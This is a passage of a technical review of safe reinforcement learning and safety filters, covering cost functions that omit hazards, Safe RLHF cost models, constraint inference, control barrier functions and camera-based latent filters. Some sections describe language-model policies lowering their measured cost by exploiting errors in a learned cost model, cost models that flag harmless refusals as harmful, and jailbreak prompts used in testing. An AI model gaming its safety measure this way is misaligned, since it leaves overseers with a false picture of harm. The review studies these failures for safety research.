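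The tail-weighted versions did better. The CVaR version clearly reduced the average cost of the worst tenth of responses compared with Safe RLHF, although its mean cost was higher. A designer who cares about the tail would want this trade-off. The VaR, CVaR and linear versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, in that the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's responses above theirs. The other versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions had the clearest advantage over Safe RLHF, while the Wang version matched it.

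These results support giving more weight to the tail, but they are weaker evidence that RAD controls severe harm. The same cost model supplied both the training signal and the tail measurements. It learned only from comparisons, so a difference in cost represents how likely annotators are to judge one response more harmful than another. A response with a cost of 20 does not necessarily do twice as much damage as one with a cost of 10. Almost all annotators may agree that an obscene insult is worse than a polite reply, but disagree about whether a subtle error in medical advice is harmful at all. The insult would then be further into the tail than the advice, and a CVaR limit on these costs would give more weight to preventing it.

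## Cost functions that omit or misjudge a hazard

A risk measure can summarise only the costs it is given. Suppose two delivery robots have the same distribution of costs per trip, but one of them also forces wheelchair users off the pavement, which the cost function does not count. The robots have the same mean, VaR, CVaR and worst-case cost, so they either both meet or both fail any limit on these measures.

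In one navigation task from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, a robot drives to a goal across a floor with eight hazardous areas and a vase. At the first level with hazards, each step inside a hazardous area adds 1 to the total cost, but hitting the vase adds nothing. A robot could therefore hit the vase on every run and still have a total cost of zero. The next level has more vases, and its cost function counts contact with them.

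### Omission and underestimation

Wang and colleagues trace each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. When the criteria for judging plans omit a hazard, the failure begins with the choice of those criteria. The system may predict the outcome correctly and still choose a harmful plan, because nothing in its reward, cost or constraints counts against the harm. When the system underestimates a hazard, the cost function includes the harm, but the system expects it to be smaller or rarer than it is. The earliest error is then often in the system's learned model of its surroundings.

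Omitting a hazard and underestimating it need different repairs. If a robot predicts one collision per 1,000 wet crossings but has ten, more data from wet roads can correct its predictions. More data will not help if the cost function leaves out wheelchair users, because even a perfect prediction of where they will be adds nothing to the cost. Underestimation is also easier to detect, because engineers can compare predicted costs with recorded costs, and an omitted hazard adds nothing to either.

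A system sometimes underestimates a hazard because of how it represents what it observes. A learned model has to compress its observations, and it may discard details that do not affect the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that these details can still matter for safety. For example, a ball rolling into the road barely affects delivery time, but a child may be running after it.

Designers can also underestimate a hazard by giving it too low a cost. Comparing predicted and recorded costs does not reveal this mistake, because both use the same wrong number. But a stricter budget can compensate for it. Suppose the true cost is never more than k times the written cost:

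c*(s, a) ≤ k × c(s, a) for every state and action.

The true total on every run is then at most k times the written total, and the same holds for the mean, VaR, CVaR and worst case. Dividing the budget by k therefore restores containment. If the cost function assigns a collision 25 instead of 100 and is otherwise correct, k is 4 and a budget of 40 has to be cut to 10. This also makes the limit four times as strict for scrapes, whose cost was already correct, so it is better to correct the collision cost if the designers know it is wrong.

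When the cost function omits a hazard, c is zero where c* is positive, so no finite k exists and even a budget of zero allows the harm. The designers have to add the hazard to the cost function, and until they do, optimisation may increase the harm, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes.

Omissions are also hard to detect from published results. Wang and colleagues discuss three studies of systems that plan or learn with a predictive model under a safety cost. All three measured outcomes using the costs the researchers had specified, and none showed that those costs covered every hazard a deployed system would meet.

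### How a cost model learns what counts as harm

Nobody has a formula for harmful text, so developers train cost models on human judgements. Dai and colleagues combined comparisons between responses with labels on each response. Let y₁ be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and y₂ the other one. Let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. Training adjusts the cost model C to minimise the average of

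−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term shrinks as the more harmful response's cost rises above the other's. The remaining terms push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. For example, a response labelled harmless adds 0.13 to the total if its cost is −2, but 2.13 if its cost is +2.

Dai and colleagues trained their language model in three rounds, with a new cost model for each. On test data, the cost models ranked 74% to 76% of pairs in the same order as the annotators. They matched the harmful or harmless label on 96% of responses in the first round and about 85% in the later two. Annotators agreed with each other on safety only about 67% of the time, so the cost models were trained on inconsistent judgments.

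The labels also depend on a list of 14 categories of harm that the researchers drew up in advance. If a response is harmful only in a way the list omits, annotators who follow the instructions will label it safe, and training will push its cost below zero. This is worse than a cost of zero because Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so a negative cost helps offset the positive costs of other harmful responses.

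### False alarms in earlier cost models

People can check a cost model's scores for harms they recognise. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the Safe RLHF cost model's scores depend more on alarming words than on a response's meaning. In one case, a user wanted to obtain sensitive information from government databases, and the reply told them not to try because social engineering is dangerous and unethical. The cost model gave this refusal a cost of 0.70, where any cost above zero indicates harm.

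The researchers trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 prompts and responses, using only safe and unsafe labels, not comparisons. It estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. They used this cost model to train a language model with their own method, CS-RLHF, and collected responses to 1,000 prompts from that language model and from one trained with Safe RLHF. Both cost models scored all the responses, and human experts judged whether they were safe. The table gives the experts' verdicts on the responses that each cost model classified as safe.

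| Cost model | Language model that wrote the responses | Passed as safe | Of these, unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The experts confirmed that at least 714 of the Safe RLHF model's responses were safe, but the older cost model passed only 86 of them, so it wrongly flagged at least 628 safe responses. It was wrong about as often as the new cost model when it passed a response. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the older cost model raises false alarms, but it does not show that this model lets through a larger share of harmful responses.

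The result was similar on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones containing alarming words. Human judges rated 400 of the Safe RLHF model's 450 responses as correct, meaning that the model answered a harmless prompt or refused a harmful one. The older cost model classified 32 as correct, and the new one classified 412 as correct.

False alarms make a constrained system less helpful, because harmless responses use up the budget. False alarms may also weaken the constraint's effect on real harm. If a cost model responds to certain words, a language model can lower its cost by avoiding those words without making its answers less harmful.

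*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also argues that learning from comparisons can push a harmless response's cost above zero. In its example, annotators label two responses safe but always rank one as more harmful. The safer response has a fixed cost of −0.9. Comparisons pull the other response's cost up, and its safety labels pull it down. If comparisons outnumber labels by about two to one, the two effects balance at a cost of 0.1, which is on the harmful side. According to the paper, this ratio would arise with only five responses, because they form ten pairs but have five labels.

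This count does not match Dai and colleagues' published formula, in which every comparison also includes the labels of both responses. With one label term per comparison, the balance is at the cost C where σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C). This gives C = −0.45, so the response stays on the harmless side. The objection would apply to a version of the training that used each label only once.

The new cost model also has limitations. The researchers acknowledge that 2,500 examples cannot cover every kind of unsafe response and that their labels do not record severity. A mildly harmful response and instructions for making a poison can both have an estimated probability of harm close to 1, so even a limit on the tail of these costs would not distinguish them. The method is "certifiable" in the sense that, with a large enough penalty, the average cost is guaranteed to exceed its limit by at most a chosen amount.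 This guarantee concerns compliance with the cost limit, and the cost model still determines what counts as harm.

### Training against a learned cost

A fairly accurate cost model may become less accurate as the policy trains, because the policy can lower its measured cost by finding responses that the model scores too low. Gao and colleagues measured the equivalent problem in reward models directly, by scoring responses with their gold-standard model. The following results on learned costs are less direct.

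Peng and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with RePO. In their tests, Safe RLHF cut Alpaca-7B's rate of unsafe responses by about five-sixths according to the cost model used for training, but by only about a third according to GPT-4o. The gap could arise because the policy learned to exploit errors in the cost model that GPT-4o does not share, or because GPT-4o graded different prompts.

The expert checks in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* avoid that problem because they use the same prompts throughout. If a language model had learned to exploit a cost model's errors, the responses that the cost model passed should be unsafe more often when they came from that language model. The Safe RLHF cost model fits this pattern. Among the responses it passed, 8.5% of those from the model trained against it were unsafe, compared with 5.7% of the others. The CS-RLHF cost model shows the opposite, with 6.2% unsafe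 from the model trained against it and 9.2% from the others. A simpler explanation for both results is that the CS-RLHF language model wrote fewer harmful responses, so each cost model had fewer to miss.

The same study also varied the weight of the cost penalty. When the weight could range from 3 to 10, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training, moved below the cost model's threshold. With a fixed weight of 30, all responses did, but many became much less helpful. The cost model that supplied the training signal also scored these responses, so the experiment does not show how many of them people would have considered safe.

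On 120 new jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF's own cost model rated 14 of CS-RLHF's responses unsafe, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. Independent human judgements also favoured CS-RLHF, but less strongly. Across 1,172 prompts, people found its responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. The researchers changed both the cost model and the training penalty, and have not yet tested how much each contributed.

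Training against a learned cost can also greatly reduce harm as people judge it. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, over which the share of responses that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Each round began with new labels on responses from the latest language model, so the next cost model could learn from mistakes that the previous one had allowed. They did not run a comparison that kept the same cost model throughout, so the benefit of this retraining is unknown.

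This evidence is weaker than the evidence for rewards. None of these experiments both varied the amount of training against a single cost model and measured harm independently. They give some reason to expect real harm to fall less than the measured cost, but none showed real harm rising.

### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Designers can try to infer a cost function from people who already behave safely, rather than write one themselves. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, they give an algorithm the reward function and observations of an expert, and assume that the expert earns as much reward as a hidden constraint allows. If the expert passes up an action that would have earned more, the algorithm treats that action as forbidden by the constraint.

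According to *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025), if an action that the expert never takes would earn more reward than the expert's behaviour, a cost function that explains the demonstrations must give it a higher expected cost. If the action would earn no more reward, the cost function gives it no extra cost, because the reward already explains why the expert avoids it.

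As a result, the algorithm can miss a hazard that the expert avoids on purpose. Suppose an operator always steers a delivery robot along a road, which takes 13 minutes. A path through a playground would take 10 minutes and a path through a building site 15, and the operator considers both dangerous. If the reward is speed, the algorithm learns to forbid the playground but not the building site, because the path through the building site is slower than the road anyway. If roadworks later increase the road time to 20 minutes, a robot that meets the learned constraint perfectly will drive through the building site.

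Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) note in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrated behaviour, so algorithms usually look for the smallest set that explains it. Searching every combination is impractical, so a common alternative is to train a model to estimate how likely each step is to come from the demonstrations, then multiply these estimates to score a whole run.

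This can make a system too cautious, because a run of 100 steps with an estimate of 99% each scores only 37%. It can also make a system reckless, because a high reward may outweigh doubts about a few steps. Papadopoulos and Vouros propose assessing individual steps instead. Their method, SafeQIL, penalises unfamiliar states and discourages the system from valuing them above the nearest demonstrated state. In the delivery example, this could keep the robot out of the building site. It could also keep the robot off a safe new cycle path, because the method treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger.

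### When a learned penalty stops working

Yue and colleagues compared inverse constrained reinforcement learning with a simpler method, inverse reward correction. The simpler method adds a correction to the reward, usually a penalty, instead of learning a separate constraint. The correction makes the expert's behaviour the best available. Their bound on the number of samples needed is lower for inverse reward correction by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

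The penalty can fail when the environment changes. In the paper's example, an unsafe path earns a reward of 2 and a safe path earns 1, but the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.2 on the unsafe path is enough to explain this choice. The table shows what happens if the rewards then change slightly.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Original reward after penalty | 0.8 | 1.0 |
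| New reward | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| New reward after penalty | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In the new environment, the policy with the highest corrected reward takes the unsafe path. A learned constraint that forbids the unsafe state would still exclude this path, whatever its reward.

Yue and colleagues tested both methods in four small simulated grids, in which an agent had to reach a target without entering forbidden squares. Each method learned from an expert in one version of a grid, then moved to a version where the agent's actions were more often random and the reward at the target was 2 to 15 times as large. Agents trained with the learned penalties entered forbidden squares in the new versions. With the learned constraints, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

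They also prove that a learned hard constraint, meaning one with a budget of zero, continues to protect in a new environment against actions that would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both environments. The proof does not cover the building site, because it was unprofitable when the algorithm learned the constraint. The guarantee also fails if the budget is above zero, because a policy may then enter a costly state as long as its total cost stays within the budget.

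### Learning from labels on whole runs

Demonstrations have to come from someone who can do the task safely and well. People often find it easier to watch a run and say whether it was safe. But one label for a whole run does not identify which steps made it unsafe, and a learning algorithm needs that information to avoid those steps.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, propose a method called TraCeS that divides responsibility among the steps. It uses a model that estimates the probability that a run so far is safe and updates it after each step. The score of a step is the new probability divided by the previous one. If the estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.48 when a robot cuts across a junction, that step has a score of 0.5. A harmless step has a score close to 1. Multiplying all the scores gives the estimated probability that the whole run is safe:

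P(run is safe) = p₀ × p₁ × … × p_(T−1).

No score can exceed 1, so later good behaviour cannot make up for an unsafe step. The model learns by adjusting these scores until their products match the labels.

Low and Kumar then require at least 90% of runs to be safe. For training, they replace this with a limit on the average sum of logarithms, E[Σ log pₜ] ≥ log 0.9, which existing algorithms can handle more easily. The replacement is stricter. A run with an estimated safety of 0.001 contributes −6.9, while the limit is about −0.105, so such runs can make up at most 1.5% of the total, even if all the others are certainly safe.

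However, the version used for training also discounts later steps, which loosens the limit. At a discount factor of 0.99, a step that halves the estimated safety counts for 0.69 at the start of a run but 0.25 at step 100. Meeting the discounted limit therefore no longer guarantees that 90% of runs are safe, even if the estimates are correct.

An earlier method, RLSF, also learns the safety of individual states from feedback on whole runs. According to Low and Kumar, it must be given the number of constraints and the budget for each, and it assumes that every cost is either 0 or 1. TraCeS needs only the labels. They report that TraCeS performed almost as well on a range of simulated control tasks as a standard constrained algorithm that was given the true costs and budget.

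A script labeled each run in these tests by adding up its true cost and checking whether the total exceeded the budget. The results therefore show that TraCeS can recover a hidden rule when every label follows it exactly. Human labelers are less consistent, as the disagreements among the Safe RLHF annotators show, and they may not notice everything the rule should cover.

### Cost functions written by language models

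Safe data can leave a learning algorithm with no examples of danger. If an operator always stops a robot just before it hits a wall, the data contain no collisions, and the last state before each stop looks safe even though the robot would otherwise have crashed.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use a language model to fill this gap. Their method, PROCO, prompts the language model with a plain-language description of the task and the safety constraint to write a cost function stricter than the description. For example, the cost function might treat being close to a wall as unsafe, as well as touching it.

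PROCO tests the cost function on up to 100 recorded unsafe steps, if any are available, and requires it to flag all of them. It also checks that the share of safe data flagged as unsafe is within a chosen range. If either test fails, the language model receives the results and tries again. PROCO then uses a learned model of the environment to simulate what could happen from the recorded states, and adds the simulated violations to the training data. This helps PROCO recognise states from which a crash has become unavoidable.

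Xue and colleagues report that safety performance improved by more than 400% on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with only safe training data. Their method addresses hazards that are described but absent from the data. It does little for hazards missing from the description, because the instruction to be strict only widens the margin around the stated danger. If the description mentions walls but not vases, and every recorded unsafe step is a wall collision, a cost function that ignores vases can pass every test.

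### Harms that nobody shows or labels

All of these methods depend on people to supply information about harm. Suppose annotators label robot runs safe or unsafe but do not consider wheelchair users. Two runs that differ only in whether the robot forces a wheelchair user into the road will get the same label, so a model can predict every label correctly and still give both runs the same cost. Adding more labels of the same kind does not correct the omission. If expert operators also force wheelchair users into the road, inverse constrained reinforcement learning will treat the behaviour as permitted.

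A learned cost function may still penalise an unlabelled hazard if it resembles a labelled one. For example, a robot that has learned to keep away from prams may also keep away from wheelchairs. But the original labels cannot be used to confirm this, because they mark runs in which wheelchair users are harmed as safe.

Finding such a hazard requires a new source of information about harm. Starting in their second round, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the language model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. This revealed more ways to produce the 14 kinds of harm on their list. Annotators still judged safety by that list, so they would have labeled a response safe if it caused only some other kind of harm.

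## Control systems that keep to the wrong safe set

A control system must never leave its safe set, such as all positions at least 2 metres from a wall. This avoids the problems of averages, because good behaviour at other times cannot make up for leaving the set. But someone still has to choose the set, and they can leave a hazard out of it as easily as out of a cost function. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), for example, calls a system safe with respect to a "user-defined" safe set.

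### What a barrier function guarantees

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems whose state x changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here u is the control input, such as steering or braking, f describes how the system moves without any input, and g describes the effect of the input. A function h defines the safe set C as all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. For a robot that must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus 2.

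The system is safe with respect to C if every run that starts in C stays in C. To achieve this, the controller must always choose an input that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh. If k is 1 per second and the robot controls its speed directly, it may approach the wall at up to 3 metres per second when h is 3, at 0.5 when h is 0.5, and not at all when h is zero. If some available input satisfies the condition in every state, h is a control barrier function.

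Ames and colleagues' main theorem is that the state never leaves C if the controller always satisfies the barrier condition, its input never changes disproportionately when the state changes slightly, and the slope of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary of C. If noise pushes the state out, a controller that satisfies the barrier condition drives it back.

A safety filter applies the theorem to an input u₀ proposed by a human driver, a neural network or any other controller. It solves

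minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

If u₀ already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it substitutes the closest input that does.

If the system starts in C, f and g are accurate, and the controller has the correct state, the theorem guarantees that the state stays in C, whatever C contains. The system is safe in the ordinary sense only if containment also holds, meaning that every state in C is acceptable.

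### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The designers want it to stay at least 2 metres away, so they write h = d − 2, where d is the distance in metres. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the lorry, h is 28 and the car is well inside the safe set. But it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so even with full braking it will hit the lorry at 10 m/s.

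This does not contradict the theorem, because h is not a control barrier function here. Its rate of change is −v, where v is the car's current speed, and the brakes cannot change that speed instantly. If the car is moving too fast, no input satisfies the condition. An engineer who only checks that h is positive will see no problem until the car can no longer stop in time.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore distinguishes the allowable set from a smaller invariant set inside it, which the system never has to leave. Ames and colleagues show how to find such a set using a fallback manoeuvre. For each state, they work out what would happen if the system began the manoeuvre immediately, and define h as the smallest margin it would have along the way. With full braking as the manoeuvre, this gives

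h(d, v) = d − 2 − v²/10.

At 20 m/s the car must now be at least 42 metres from the lorry. The rate of change of h also depends on the braking b, since ḣ = −v(1 − b/5). At 52 metres, h is 10, and with k = 0.5 per second the condition is 20(1 − b/5) ≤ 5, so the filter requires braking of at least 3.75 m/s². At 92 metres, it lets the driver stay at 20 m/s.

The new formula depends on the assumed braking rate. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop. At 42 metres h is zero, so the formula still places the car in the safe set, but even with full braking the car would hit the lorry at about 14 m/s.

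Other assumptions are harder to spot. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the vehicle ahead, τ is a minimum time gap and v is the car's speed. With τ at 2 seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s must keep a gap of 60 metres, although it needs 90 metres to stop. The 60-metre gap is enough if the vehicle ahead also needs a long distance to stop, but not if a crash stops that vehicle almost instantly.

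### Filters that learn from camera images

Nobody has a simple formula for the state of a bag of sweets or a pan of melting wax. For such tasks, researchers train a world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, z, and predicts how each action will change it. They also train a classifier ℓ(z) on labelled examples, so that it is negative for failures and positive otherwise. They then calculate a safety value,

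V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. V is the lowest value of ℓ that the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A positive V therefore means that, according to the model, the system can still avoid failure. The filter steps in when a proposed action would bring V too close to zero.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents a barrier-function filter that makes small corrections instead of switching abruptly to a fallback policy. When a robot arm had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents, safe completions rose from 38% to 80%. The method assumes that the observations show whether a failure has occurred, which is reasonable for a spill.

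### The hot plate, the wax and the rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied what happens when that assumption is false. They simulated a vehicle that heats up on a circular hot plate and cools down elsewhere. On a heat scale from 0 to 1, anything above 0.8 is unsafe. Infrared images show the heat directly. Colour images show no sign of it while the vehicle is on the plate, and an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves.

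In one experiment, the vehicle started on the plate with little heat. A filter trained on colour and infrared images drove it off before it overheated. A filter trained on colour images alone stopped the vehicle and kept it on the plate, where it overheated without ever looking burnt.

The training labels were correct because they came from the vehicle's true heat. But on the plate, a cool vehicle and an overheated one look the same in colour, and burnt vehicles appear only off the plate. The colour-only filter therefore treated leaving the plate as the cause of the damage. Such a filter could even stop a controller from driving the vehicle to safety.

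Kim and colleagues then tested a real robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The ordinary controller never moved the pan, so the filter had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. In 20 trials, the colour-only filter let the wax overheat 85% of the time. The filter trained with infrared images lifted the pan in time in every trial.

The colour-only filter often intervened before the limit but then left the pan where it was. Its world model's predictions did little to favour lifting the pan, and in one example it wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to overheating. When Kim and colleagues tested predictions over 16 time steps, the colour-only model wrongly classified about 15% of cases as unsafe, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared images. Both wrongly classified about 2% as safe. Most of the colour-only model's errors were therefore false alarms, but false alarms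 are dangerous when they concern the only action that would prevent harm.

In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A colour camera can show a spill after it happens but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. Kim and colleagues turned off the filter and ran 50 trials with a full bottle. The image-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

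### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reveals about a safe-or-unsafe label Y. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their measure is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

The score is 0 if the observation contains no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. It is estimated by training a simple classifier on the world model's encoding of each observation and checking how much probability the classifier gives to the correct labels. In the wax experiment, the score was 0.221 for colour images, 0.801 for infrared images and 0.853 for both together.

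The colour images looked better when judged by accuracy, which was 87% for them and 97% for infrared. This can happen when most examples are safe. If 90% are safe, a classifier that ignores the image and always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time but scores zero on Kim and colleagues' measure.

The estimate is a lower bound, so a low score may also mean that the classifier is poor. A model can fail to predict harm even when the score is high. In the rice experiment, colour images scored 0.962 because they show spills clearly, but the model still failed to predict the spills. Kim and colleagues therefore test predictions separately. Both tests need correct labels, which in the wax experiment came from the infrared camera. Engineers could not calculate the score without an instrument that detects the harm.

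### Two repairs and their cost in caution

To repair the wax filter, Kim and colleagues trained a new world model that received only colour images but had to predict infrared images as well. The colour images still did not show the temperature, and the score stayed low, at 0.15. But the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had probably learned that lifting reduces the risk of overheating, but it still could not detect how hot the wax was, so it tended to act too early. It lifted the pan at about 67°C on average, with a wide spread, while the filter with an infrared camera lifted it at about 71°C.

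For the rice, they kept the same world models and made the filters stricter. They used recordings of 50 spills to choose thresholds that should let through at most about 12% of spill-causing actions. The image-only filter had to block any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with a touch sensor could use a threshold of 24%. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

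| | Images only | Images and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: arm poured and spilled rice | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: arm made the harmless pouring motion | 18% | 60% |

The image-only filter still could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, so it became safer by blocking nearly everything. It allowed pouring about as rarely with an empty bottle as with a full one. Even then, one full bottle in seven spilled, which may be acceptable for rice but not for boiling oil.

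### When a wrong model is still safe

A model can be wrong and still keep a system safe if it errs towards pessimism. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, state this precisely. Their model predicts a set of possible next states for each state and action, and they require that set to include the true next state. They then look for a feasible zone, a collection of state-action pairs with two properties:

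- Every state in the zone satisfies the safety constraint.
- After every action in the zone, each state that the model considers possible also has an action in the zone.

Whichever state comes next, the system has another permitted action. The true next state is always among those the model predicts as possible, so the system never breaks the constraint, even if most of the model's other predictions are wrong.

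In the braking example, suppose the designers know only that the brakes can deliver between 2.5 and 5 m/s². They must plan for 2.5 and keep 82 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s. If test drives rule out anything below 4 m/s², the distance falls to 52 metres. Yang and colleagues' method works similarly. It collects data within the zone, uses them to rule out some of the predicted states, and enlarges the zone. In simulations of standard control tasks, the zone grew without any violations.

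The method takes the constraint itself as given. Assuming weaker brakes makes the car keep further from the lorry, but does not make it avoid a cyclist whom the constraint leaves out.

A pessimistic model must also leave at least one action that counts as safe, so a pessimistic model of the hotplate would be useful only if it still predicted that lifting the pan keeps the wax from overheating. If it predicts overheating whatever the robot does, the feasible zone is empty and the filter has no basis for choosing to lift the pan.

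In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust how pessimistic a robot's safety filter is while the robot is working. An optimistic world model may predict harmless results for unsafe actions, causing the filter to intervene too late. Their filter compares predicted latent states with those it later infers from observations. It uses the recent errors to build a set of plausible latent states and acts on the lowest safety value in that set, so it becomes more cautious after poor predictions. But if the latent state leaves out a relevant quantity, such as the temperature of wax being heated, the predictions can be accurate while the wax burns.

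Planning for bad cases can still help when observations are incomplete. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports better safety from a filter that allows for disturbances in the latent state, even in a test where the environment had no randomness and the uncertainty came from limited observations and errors in the learned model.

### Barrier functions with a risk limit

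Planning for every possible outcome can make a controller so cautious that no input satisfies its constraints. Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, limit the tail risk instead. They study heavy off-road vehicles, which can skid or roll over, and whose sensors give noisy readings. The noise makes ḣ uncertain, so Liao and Yang apply a CVaR limit and require the average of its worst 5% of values to satisfy the barrier condition. If ḣ follows a bell curve, that average is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, and the condition becomes

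(mean of ḣ) − 2.06 × (standard deviation of ḣ) ≥ −α(h).

Noisier readings therefore require a larger margin. A value more than 2.06 standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 2%, which matches Liao and Yang's bound on the probability of a violation at each step. Their simulated vehicle never crossed the boundary. The bound guarantees much less, because the sensors take 20 readings a second and the 2% limits on the risk at each step add up to 100% after 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds.

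### How many safe actions a filter refuses

When a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent state, a filter that refuses an action in one must refuse it in the other. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much caution this forces on a filter. They group recorded actions with similar latent states and movements into cells. The "overlap" is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

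If a filter makes one decision per cell and must refuse every unsafe action in the data, it must also refuse every safe action that shares a cell with an unsafe one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse. If a cell contains one unsafe action and 99 safe ones, all 99 count toward the overlap.

Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball towards a goal. A block appeared in a random place and was visible only in the camera images. The first design trained a classifier on the planner's latent state, which had been learned without safety labels. The second also used safety labels to train the world model. The third left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder on safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

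| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the hazard | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other designs. The planner also reached 72% of reachable goals with no filter, but 37% of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the separate encoder, these collision rates fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters kept wall collisions to 1% or less, but they often stopped the ball before it reached a goal or an obstacle.

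The 2% limit covers all hazards together, so good performance around walls let the first filter meet it without detecting the block. The filter accepted 15% of the actions that the block made unsafe. Mootz and colleagues also tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. It never distinguished between the two scenes.

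The share of safe actions refused also depends on how strict the limit is. If the filters may accept only 0.2% of unsafe actions, the first refuses 67% of safe actions and the one with the separate encoder refuses 28%. If they may accept 20%, all three refuse about 4%. The overlap changes with cell size, because smaller cells mix fewer safe and unsafe actions, so it is useful only for comparing designs with the same number of cells.

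These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated the filters on random actions, so the guarantee does not extend to the actions a planner chooses. This limit matters because, in Thind and colleagues' industrial simulations, safety margins that covered most random designs often failed for the designs an optimiser selected.

### Constraints that users set at run time

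In most latent filters, designers fix the constraint before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose it later by supplying an image of an outcome to avoid. For example, if a robot arm is sweeping chocolates across a table, the image might show chocolates in a forbidden area. The filter compares the current scene with the image and steps in before the two become too similar. During training, any image in the data can serve as the outcome to avoid, so users do not have to retrain the filter for each new constraint.

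In a simulated driving task, AnySafe kept the vehicle out of the forbidden area in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for a similar filter trained for a single fixed area. All these runs began in states from which the vehicle could have stayed safe. On the real table, AnySafe also recognised a forbidden area that three fixed filters failed to detect. This area lay between two of those used in an earlier test.

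AnySafe's users or designers have to define similarity by labelling examples. In the sweeping task, the labels came from the objects' positions in the image, so they did not record whether an object was fragile or hot. Users or designers also have to choose how often the filter may fail to recognise a forbidden scene. Lowering that rate from 10% to 1% made the arm stay further from the forbidden area.

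This rate applies to recognising similar scenes, and the robot can fail more often. In the driving task, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the filter to miss at most 0.5% of similar scenes, but the vehicle entered the forbidden area in 7.6% of runs. The calibration does not cover errors in the learned safety values or in the fallback policy.

Finally, the user has to think of the harm and find a picture of it. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claims to images the world model was trained on. Some harms are invisible to the camera. A colour photograph of wax at 75°C may look much like one of wax at 70°C, so it would be a poor way to tell the robot to stay below 72°C.

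## Budgets set at the wrong level or over the wrong unit

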